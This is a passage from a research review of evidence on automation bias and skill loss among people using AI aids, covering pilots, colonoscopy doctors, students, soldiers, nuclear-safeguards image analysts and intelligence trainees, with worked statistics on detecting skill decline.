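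The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that normally identify such faults. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters. All five who didn't strayed from their altitude. In another test, the airspeed readings became false, as they had on Air France 447, and 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots triggered it at least four times. The pilots could still notice a problem, but many had trouble working out what it was. Noticing alone may be enough to make people feel that their skill is intact.

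About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated, and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots keep their skills if they actively follow the automation and lose them if they don't. That interpretation is reasonable, but pilots who are easily distracted might have been poor navigators before they used a flight computer.

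The experiment shows that these pilots navigated poorly, but it only suggests that they once navigated well, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly on radio beacons, and none still practised with them, so atrophy is the most likely explanation. But their own reports are weak evidence, since those who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the rest.

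The finding that hand-flying skill survives is also less certain than it looks, because a study of 16 pilots could easily miss a modest decline. An expert quoted by Inside Science considered that number reasonable for such an expensive experiment. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach and reports that automation erodes fine-motor flying skill. Hand skills do fade, though probably more slowly than thinking skills.

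### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI aid can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

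In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after each centre introduced an AI aid. After introducing the aid, the centres turned it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

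Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before they had the AI aid (226 of 795), and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards (145 of 648). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

But other things changed besides the doctors' skill. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The doctors may also have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took.

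The detection rate with AI was also lower, at 25.3%, than the 28.4% that the same doctors had earlier achieved without it, although trials have generally found that such aids raise detection. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both this rate and the later unaided rate. The data also fit Budzyń and colleagues' explanation that AI had weakened the doctors' unaided work, and that trials comparing AI with such doctors therefore exaggerate its benefit.

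Chance may explain some of the variation between centres. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, saw it fall by 12.1 percentage points, but a centre that has had an unusually good quarter will tend to drop back anyway. This regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, because the researchers did not select the centres for their high rates and all four declined. The fall was also concentrated among a few doctors. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which is well within the range of chance.

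Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone with decades of experience seems unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without the aid. That would be a lapse of attention, and attention can recover much faster than knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion* classes the finding as a "signal", its term for evidence that suggests a hypothesis but cannot confirm it.

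A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (June 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This is a rougher measure than counting those in which the doctor found an adenoma, because it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

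| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on alternating days |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the group's final results were almost the same as its first. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that results differed between the two countries because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If the effect disappears once doctors stop using AI altogether, it looks more like reduced vigilance than atrophy.

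The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the aid while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors' first and last periods were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced group is also wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%.

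Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single Japanese centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 matched procedures, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve in the rooms without AI, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Here too, the experience doctors gained over three years could have offset some loss of skill.

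*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The centre did not assign patients at random, so sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI. Still, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady while she gets worse at finding what matters most, so tests for skill loss have to score serious findings separately.

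Together, these results suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely after a few months of using AI. They do not rule out a drop in unaided performance while people are regularly using the aid. Such a drop would still be a concern for an organisation, because the aid is most likely to fail during a period when everyone is used to having it.

### When people never learn the skill

If a trainee has always worked with an aid, her employer has to compare her unaided skill with that of people who learned without the aid. Comparing her with her own past would miss a skill she never developed, because her unaided score may rise every year and still be far below what earlier trainees reached at the same stage.

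*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them had access to instructions and the web, and the researchers prompted a randomly chosen half to use an AI assistant as well. On a quiz about what they had learned, the engineers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Those with AI did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill they would need to check the assistant's work.

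The participants were software engineers, not schoolchildren, so beginners aren't the only people who can fail to acquire a skill. An experienced analyst who moves from fertiliser plants to shipyards has to learn a new field, and an aid could keep her from learning it while her old skills remain intact. However, participants took the quiz straight after one task, so it didn't measure how much either group would have known months later. Wu and colleagues add that some ways of using AI in the same experiment kept people mentally engaged and preserved their learning.

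Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a school experiment to test whether the design of the AI aid matters. Tsipursky (2026) reports in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot, with an AI tutor that guided them through problems without simply giving the solution, or with no AI.

| Compared with students without AI | Practice with the aid | Later exam without it |
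|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have ranked both aids far above ordinary lessons. The exam showed that the chatbot had harmed learning, while the tutor had neither harmed nor measurably improved it. The tutor's 127% gain in practice scores came almost entirely from what students could do with its help.

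AI can also teach people skills they keep when it is unavailable. Tsipursky reports on a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at one firm, where an AI assistant suggested replies during live conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, with larger gains among newer staff, and they kept some of the improvement during outages. The outages were not a planned experiment, so the evidence is suggestive, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI assistance always erodes skill.

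The difference may come from what the learner does with the help. A support agent sees how the customer reacts to a suggested reply and soon faces a similar customer, whereas a student who copies a solution can move on without understanding it. In the puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues found that people who spent more of their time thinking before asking for help improved more. The number of requests made no difference once the researchers accounted for initial ability and this independent effort.

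That part of the experiment showed only a correlation, and better learners may choose to think for longer. The randomized part gives weaker support. People who could get help easily improved less than those who had no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. They were just as accurate in the final test, but took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had no AI. An employer who scored only accuracy would have seen no effect, so a test of unaided skill should also record time.

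### How the three failures feed one another

Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and his colleagues studied accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When the accountants lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Lenharo.

An accountant could reach that point through a series of small, sensible decisions. The system handles the routine entries, so she gets less practice at them and finds it harder to spot a wrong figure. Checking then takes longer and catches fewer errors, so she checks fewer figures and relies on the system more. Checking was also how she learned what the system did with unusual entries. As she does less of it, she understands the system less well and no longer knows which figures deserve a second look, which gives her another reason not to check.

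Suppose the system makes 50 mistakes a year. At first the accountant checks half of its output and recognises 80% of the mistakes she looks at, so she catches 20 and misses 30. Some years later she checks 30% and recognises 60%, so she catches nine and misses 41, although the system is no worse. If its makers have meanwhile halved its mistakes to 25, she misses only about 20, and the accounts contain fewer errors than they did at first even though her checking has declined.

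The accountants' forgetting is a possible result of such a loop, but it doesn't prove that each step caused the next. A person could forget a routine task through disuse alone, without trusting the system too much. The pilots whose attention wandered more were also worse at navigating unaided, which is some evidence for one link.

An employer can watch for the loop by tracking how many of the aid's outputs people check, how well they predict its mistakes, and how they score without it. The amount of checking will probably change first, because people can stop checking within days, but skill takes longer to fade. An employer who tests only unaided skill may therefore discover the loop late.

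### Detecting a decline in a small team

Most organisations have data on how much their staff use AI, but such data can't reveal a loss of skill. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that usage records cover tasks and outputs but not whether people could do the tasks alone. Fan proposes linking the records to independent tests, with users' consent.

Scoring everyday work on days without the aid seems like an easy way to get such a test, but it takes a surprising number of cases. The usual formula for comparing a rate *p*₁ before with a rate *p*₂ after is

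*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *n* is the number of cases in each period. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting a real change. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820 cases before the aid arrives and 820 after.

The 19 Polish doctors did about 42 examinations each in the three months before AI was introduced. At that pace, one doctor would need nearly five years to reach 820 examinations, and then another five after AI was introduced. Detecting a smaller fall, of three percentage points from the same starting rate, would take about 3,400 examinations per period.

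Researchers can underestimate these numbers too. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per period in each group of doctors, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The formula above gives about 1,370. Their inexperienced group did only 476 in the final period, so not detecting a decline in that group is weak evidence that none occurred.

Everyday cases are an inefficient test because many contain nothing to find. Suppose 40% of patients have an adenoma. A doctor who finds one in 28.4% of all patients finds it in 71% of those who have one, and a fall to 22.4% means that she now finds it in 56%. If doctors instead watch recorded examinations that all contain an adenoma, detecting that fall takes about 158 recordings per period rather than 820 everyday cases, or about 32 recordings for each of five doctors. The test should also include some recordings without an adenoma, because otherwise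 a doctor could score perfectly by calling everything suspicious.

Analysts can be tested in a similar way with a set of folders, each containing a known fact for them to find. Reading a folder takes much longer than watching a recording, so a small team may have to settle for detecting large declines. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of facts found takes about 80 folders per period, or about seven per person for a team of 12. The formula treats the folders as independent, but in a team that small, a few people who decline sharply can dominate the result. A tester can get more information from each folder by planting several facts of varying difficulty and recording how long the analyst takes to find them.

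An employer needs to test people before they start using the aid. If it tests them only after two years, it can't tell a decline from a weakness they always had, a problem that also arises with the pilots. A single baseline test is also risky, since an unusually good score will make the next one look like a decline. Testing twice before introducing the aid would show how much scores vary on their own and how much people improve just from repeating the test. The tester needs two equally difficult sets of cases, and can give them to half the team in the reverse order. If the organisation introduces the aid to one team at a time, it can compare the teams using it with those still waiting, a comparison the Polish study lacked.

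An organisation that already uses an AI aid can have its analysts reassess, without the aid, old cases that the team assessed before the aid was introduced, and compare the two sets of results. Later evidence must have settled the correct answers to these cases. The people and their deadlines may have changed since then, so only a large gap would be meaningful. The organisation can also test whether its analysts can do the work to an acceptable standard today without the aid. This needs no baseline, because an analyst who misses half the suspicious deliveries is a danger whether or not she used to find them.

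People try harder when they know someone is testing them. This makes tests less accurate for estimating everyday performance, but it helps to separate lost skill from lost attention. If the Polish doctors had scored as well on recordings in March as in September but still found fewer adenomas in their patients, the problem would have been vigilance, and more training in recognising adenomas would not have helped. If their scores on the recordings had fallen too, they would have needed practice.

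### Which skills an organisation can let go

Some skills aren't worth the time it takes to keep them. Lenharo notes that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way, and most drivers seem content with that. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in the same article, hopes that awareness of deskilling will prompt people to consider which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to hand over.

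The argument also applies to medicine. The number of adenomas a doctor finds without AI wouldn't matter if every colonoscopy used AI, the AI never broke down, and doctors did better with it than they used to do alone. The last condition is the weak point. In Poland, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that AI had made the old skill unnecessary.

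A workable rule is to let a skill go only if the answer to all of these questions is no:

- If the aid failed, would someone need the skill before the organisation could repair or replace the aid?
- Does anyone use the skill to catch the aid's mistakes?
- Do learners need it to acquire another skill that the organisation intends to keep?

An analyst can safely forget how to format references. A broken formatting tool delays a report by only an hour, any reader can see a misplaced comma, and formatting doesn't teach her to judge shipments. But forgetting how to read raw delivery records would be unsafe, because she would need that skill if the aid went down during an urgent week, she can't check a summary without it, and she learned to recognise strange deliveries by reading ordinary ones.

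People can sometimes give up doing a task but keep an easier skill for checking the result. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that a calculator's answer is ten times too large, if she can estimate. Similarly, an airline that retires its radio-beacon equipment can let its pilots forget how to tune it, as long as they can still keep track of where the aircraft is. Casner's pilots had kept the less important skill, since nearly all of them could tune the beacon but most then lost track of where they were.

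The rule doesn't require everyone to keep every skill. If the analysts need someone who can read a shipping manifest in the original language, two people out of 12 may be enough, as long as one of them is always available and both still pass the test. The answers can also change. A new version of the aid may start making mistakes in work that nobody has checked for years, and by then the organisation may have no one left who can recognise them.

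## What trials in intelligence, military, nuclear and security work have found

Most of the evidence on automation bias and lost skill comes from aviation, medicine and education. A few researchers have tested people on tasks closer to an intelligence analyst's, such as identifying aircraft, approving air strikes, answering questions from a folder of news reports and finding cooling towers in photographs. In the largest trial, soldiers trusted a machine less than a human colleague. In the nuclear research, people overlooked a larger share of an aid's mistakes as it became more accurate. These findings seem to conflict, but they can both be true because the researchers measured different things.

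### Cadets and enemy aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked whether future army officers are more or less prone to automation bias than other people. In May 2025 they ran a survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or under and had some university education.

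Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft from partly obscured pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

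| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after a recommendation, descriptive tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer after a recommendation, text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

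The paper gives two different sets of switching rates and doesn't explain the difference. In both sets, cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public did. These rates don't measure automation bias, because a switch can correct a mistake as well as introduce one.

Kahn and colleagues measured switches to wrong advice in the five easier rounds, where a person could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds and the public in 143 of 1,592. These totals seem to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. If 702 people each had five easier rounds and 45% of those came with AI advice, the total would be about 1,580. The rate per piece of wrong advice is therefore about twice what these totals give, which matches the adjusted estimates in the last row.

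Even the adjusted figures understate over-reliance, because people who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it. If people's first answers were right as often as in practice, cadets who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice switched to the wrong answer about 11% of the time, and members of the public did so about 35% of the time.

The practice scores are the best reason to doubt that this gap reflects attitudes to AI. The task had only two possible answers, so guessing would give a score of about 50%. The public scored only 52% in the practice rounds, even with no time pressure and no hidden information, so most of them apparently couldn't do the task or weren't trying. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, and it would be hard to call them biased for ignoring evidence they couldn't interpret.

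The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure ability poorly. A person who is right 77% of the time will score three or lower about one time in three, so the adjustment probably left much of the difference in ability uncorrected.

The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets all attended an American academy and were volunteers who earned a small course credit, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public. People had also seen far more of AI by 2025 than in 2022. Kahn and colleagues consider the surveys comparable because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is a fair point about the task, but people may still have treated advice from an AI differently in 2025 than in 2022.

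The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' results, but concede that they can't prove it. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis included the other factors. This is evidence against the idea that the training helped by teaching cadets about AI, though their general training in high-stakes decisions might still have helped.

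The public sample came from a larger study of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. In that study, automation bias varied with people's background in AI in a way that resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. A short introduction to AI could therefore make staff trust it too much, though a survey at one point in time can't show that learning caused the overconfidence.

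The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the source was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-placed trust. It would be sensible in real work, where tested systems are usually better. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it could not help the cadets tell good advice from bad.

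The paper also reports "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice, in both groups. About half of that advice was correct, so this figure would mean people rejected correct advice roughly nine times in ten. The count almost certainly includes people who had already given the correct answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The measure therefore gives little support to their conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias.

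### Soldiers who preferred a human source

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes a much larger trial. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI system for military targeting and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

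*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. This preference was especially strong when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

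The Australian Army Research Centre suggests that people who work with an AI aid may not always take its data into account, although most researchers assume they do. It bases this on realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, in which researchers recorded people's behaviour instead of relying on surveys alone.

These results are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically do what a machine recommends. But Shereshevsky's trial measured whether people approved the strike, and his account mentions no test with recommendations known to be wrong. The trial therefore can't show how often people accept an AI's mistakes. It also can't show algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would have been better.

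A group can trust an AI less than a colleague and still accept most of its errors. Suppose officers review 100 recommendations from human colleagues and 100 from an AI system, and ten in each set name the wrong building. The officers approve 80 of the human recommendations but only 65 of the AI's, and those 65 include six of the AI's ten wrong ones.

The same gap in the evidence makes the effect of the extra information hard to interpret. The information may have helped participants judge each strike on its merits, and according to the abstract it led to more thoughtful evaluations. Or it may just have made the AI's recommendations more persuasive. Designers who want people to approve the right strikes need to know which happened, and finding out would require some wrong recommendations with equally detailed explanations.

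Distrust of a machine can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Why a soldier might refuse what an analyst accepts

An officer can reject a recommended strike by withholding approval, while an analyst has to open forty reports to reject a summary. Because of this difference in effort, they might respond to an aid in opposite ways even if they trusted it equally.

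Blame may increase the difference. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people judge harmful actions more severely than harmful inaction, even when the outcomes are the same. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong building has clearly acted, while an analyst who passes on an incomplete summary may not feel that she has made a decision. This explanation fits both sets of results, but none of these trials tested it.

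Workload could also matter. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. A team working 250 eight-hour days a year would have two and a half days to consider each of the 100 targets, but less than ten minutes for each of the AI's. People who are sceptical of an AI in an experiment may not have time to act on their scepticism after months of such work.

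Battlefield evidence of automation bias is inconclusive. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes the paper on reports from Gaza that many Israeli operators approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that early reporting of this kind was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators may have been following a policy, in which case retraining them to be more sceptical would do little because the commanders' threshold would stay the same.

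Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a more profound danger than automation bias. He and Yuval Shany argue that armed forces often attack fewer targets than the law allows, partly because they lack the capacity to attack more, and that AI could remove that limit. This could lead to far more destruction even if every strike were lawful. He presents this as a theoretical argument, not an empirical finding. It implies that a force could pass every test for automation bias and still do great harm with its AI aid.

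### Missed targets in nuclear images

The military trials provide little evidence about omission errors. In the West Point experiment, people could change their answer only after receiving a recommendation, so it could not show what they do when an aid gives no recommendation. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, studied this problem for nuclear safeguards, where inspectors and analysts search large numbers of images for signs of undeclared activity.

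Misses are especially serious in nuclear safeguards work. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools* that the safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has said it has zero tolerance for misses by some of its machine-learning tools. No tool can meet that standard alone, so the agency depends on people to find what the tools miss.

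In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues tested how well people search images with a simulated aid. The participants, most of them online workers, searched cloudy grey images for a letter T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. The aid drew a box around anything it identified as a T. The researchers varied how often it was right, from 50% to 95% of the time, and whether its errors were false alarms or misses.

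People judged 79% of the images correctly without an aid and did better with one, even one that was right only half the time. A likely reason is that a correct box saves people a long search, and they can quickly dismiss a wrong one.

On Sandia's task, overall accuracy kept rising as the aid improved, but people caught a smaller share of its remaining errors. They also answered faster, which suggests that they had stopped searching the images carefully. In the earlier invented example, by contrast, a similar drop in checking outweighed the first improvement in the aid.

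*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) found that an aid's misses did more harm than its false alarms. Misses reduced participants' accuracy at every level of aid accuracy, whereas false alarms reduced it only when the aid was at its most accurate. Participants often failed to find more than half of the targets that the aid had left unmarked. A person can check a false alarm by looking inside the marked box, but to find a miss she has to search the whole image as if she had no aid.

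The team then replaced the letters with photographs and asked people to find the curved cooling towers common at nuclear power stations. The aid was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, online workers did worse than they did with no aid. This time false alarms misled them too, probably because many of them didn't know exactly what such a tower looks like. A small group of nuclear fuel specialists from Sandia did better with the aid than without it when it was right, and no worse when it was wrong.

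The specialists' result is more encouraging than that of the mammography experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The difference may lie in the task, since a specialist can recognise a cooling tower at a glance, but deciding how suspicious a breast image looks takes judgement. Expertise probably protects people best from wrong suggestions when the evidence is clear, but much of an analyst's evidence is ambiguous. Gastelum and colleagues also expect safeguards experts to behave more like novices when they assess unfamiliar equipment.

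One recommendation is to adjust detection aids to miss fewer targets, even though this produces more false alarms. Whether this works depends on how rare the targets are. Suppose 20 of 10,000 photographs show an undeclared facility, and reviewers find half of the facilities that the aid fails to mark.

| Setting of the aid | Facilities marked | False alarms | Facilities lost if reviewers accept every correct mark | Facilities lost if they dismiss one correct mark in ten |
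|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 | 100 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Lenient | 19 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

Reviewers lose fewer facilities with the lenient setting in both columns. But fewer than 2% of its marks are correct, compared with 14% under the strict setting, so reviewers are more likely to become careless with the lenient aid. If they dismiss one correct mark in ten with the lenient aid and none with the strict one, they lose 2.4 facilities with the lenient aid and 2 with the strict one, and they check 900 more false alarms with the lenient aid. Gastelum and colleagues acknowledge that too many false alarms make people disengage. They expect reviewers to consult colleagues about doubtful marks, which seems reasonable for a few dozen marks but less so for a thousand.

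### Intelligence students with an AI tool

The fertiliser-plant analyst works mostly with text, and the trial closest to her job took place in Germany. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, recruited 30 soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies. They excluded one for technical reasons, leaving 14 who used an AI tool and 15 who did not.

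Each participant received 50 news articles about the poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing and the rest were irrelevant. Participants had 25 minutes to answer a commander's questions and cite their sources, then five more minutes to judge how likely various claims were.

The AI tool answered questions in ordinary language with references to the articles, summarised each article, and highlighted names, places and dates. The other group had a basic tool with keyword search, which showed the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary. Seven experienced military analysts did the same task with the basic tool and no time limit, and the researchers scored participants' answers against theirs.

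| Type of question | Average points with AI | Average points without AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answer | 7.1 | 4.6 | 55% |
| Longer factual answer | 5.4 | 2.8 | 91% |
| Explanation or argument | 5.7 | 4.1 | 40% |
| All questions | 18.2 | 11.5 | 59% |

The overall difference was statistically significant. The AI group's likelihood estimates were also somewhat closer to the experts', but its members were no more confident in their own estimates.

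Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tool helps mainly with direct, factual questions, and helps less as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous. The scores support this only weakly. The AI group did 40% better on the questions that required an argument. The difference was not significant on any of those tasks, but with only 29 participants, a real difference could easily go undetected. The gain was also largest for the longer factual answers, not the simplest ones.

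The trial shows more clearly that the tool helped people who were short of time. Both groups scored lower on the later questions, as time ran out. It doesn't show how much the tool would help someone with a week to read the same 50 articles. Nitzl and colleagues also infer that AI saves time, because the experts took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes and the AI group took 30 minutes. But the group without AI also took 30 minutes, which was the time limit.

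Two of the commander's questions contained a false assumption. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, when none had. The AI search answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that looked like an answer. These questions could have been a natural test of automation bias, but Nitzl and colleagues don't report how many participants repeated the tool's mistakes. An agency that repeats the trial should include more such questions and compare the two groups' answers to them.

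The design of the summaries also affects which errors an analyst has to look for. When the developers let the language model rewrite articles in its own words, it added information from its training data that wasn't in the source, so they made it shorten the text mainly by deleting parts of sentences. This reduces invented facts but can remove important details, and Sandia's results suggest that people are worse at noticing missing information than at rejecting false information. Participants rated the summaries more highly than the tool's other features.

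Agreement with seven experts is a reasonable way to score answers about simple facts, such as how many people were injured. It works less well for contested questions, because experts can make the same mistake, and a student who noticed something they had missed would get no points for it.

### When there is plenty of time

Many analysts have days to work, whereas the cadets had seconds and the intelligence students had minutes. Stein argued in 2026 that slow document review removes time pressure but adds habituation, offloading and diffused responsibility. Stein did not measure these effects, though some of the older experiments support parts of the argument.

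An analyst could get used to summaries with no visible errors and leave the reading to the aid because checking is tedious. Lyell and Coiera's finding about people with a single task supports this. Responsibility becomes diffuse when she expects her supervisor to catch mistakes and he assumes that she has read the originals, a point supported by Skitka's finding about pairs. With extra time, though, she can still check the summaries, and her employer can require her to do so.

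Pfaff, also writing in 2026, made an argument about framing, mentoring and convergence among intelligence analysts, but likewise did not measure them. The fertiliser plant example illustrates the first two. If the aid's summary lists the port delivery under "routine purchases", the analyst may never consider another explanation. If a junior colleague used to write the morning summary and she used to correct it, the aid has removed one of his main chances to learn from her.

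Convergence means that analysts who use the same aid reach the same conclusions, including the same wrong ones. Suppose three analysts read the folder separately, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking the port report. If their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 0.8% chance that all three overlook it (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose they all rely on one summary that has a 5% chance of leaving the report out. If the report is left out, each analyst has a 30% chance of opening the original and noticing the omission.

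Each analyst now has only a 3.5% chance of missing the report, a great improvement, but the chance that all three miss it has roughly doubled to 1.7% (0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). An agency that evaluated its analysts one at a time would see only the improvement. The real increase could be smaller or absent, because analysts share training and sources, so their mistakes would probably be somewhat related even without an aid. The agency could find out by having several analysts assess the same folders and counting how often they all make the same mistake.

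### What nobody has measured

None of these trials followed people long enough to detect a loss of skill. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the German students used their tool for half an hour. No researchers tested how well working analysts did their job unaided before they got an aid and again after a year or two of using it. The concern that AI will deskill analysts therefore rests on evidence about people in other occupations, such as pilots, doctors and accountants.

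The trials also provide very little evidence about working analysts of any kind. The participants were mostly cadets, students and online workers. The Israeli personnel approved or rejected strikes rather than working out what a set of reports meant. Experienced analysts took part in the German trial only to provide a benchmark, and there were few Sandia specialists. Nitzl and colleagues assume that experienced analysts would find the AI tool even more useful than the students did, but they didn't test this, and the experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial gained nothing from their aid.

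Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid-career and late-career officers, and for laboratory experiments with whole teams. These experiments would show whether the cadets' results apply to people with more authority and older habits.

Nobody has published a count of the suspicious deliveries that analysts notice before and after an aid takes over their reading. Intelligence agencies may have run trials that they haven't published, since their tools and weaknesses are secret. The colonoscopy studies, which made comparable counts, are the nearest public substitute.

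## Arranging each case so that errors are caught

An organisation can change how many errors its analysts catch by choosing what an analyst sees first, what she has to write down before she sees more, and how easily she can reach the evidence behind a claim. It doesn't have to replace the aid or retrain anyone. Researchers have tested several of these arrangements, mostly on doctors and online volunteers. All of them have drawbacks, and some protect people from bad advice partly by making them ignore good advice too.

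### Answering before seeing the advice

People tend to adjust too little from the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. An analyst who starts with a summary in which nothing at the fertiliser plant has changed will read each report looking for a reason to depart from that view. If she writes down her own view before reading the summary, she anchors on that instead.

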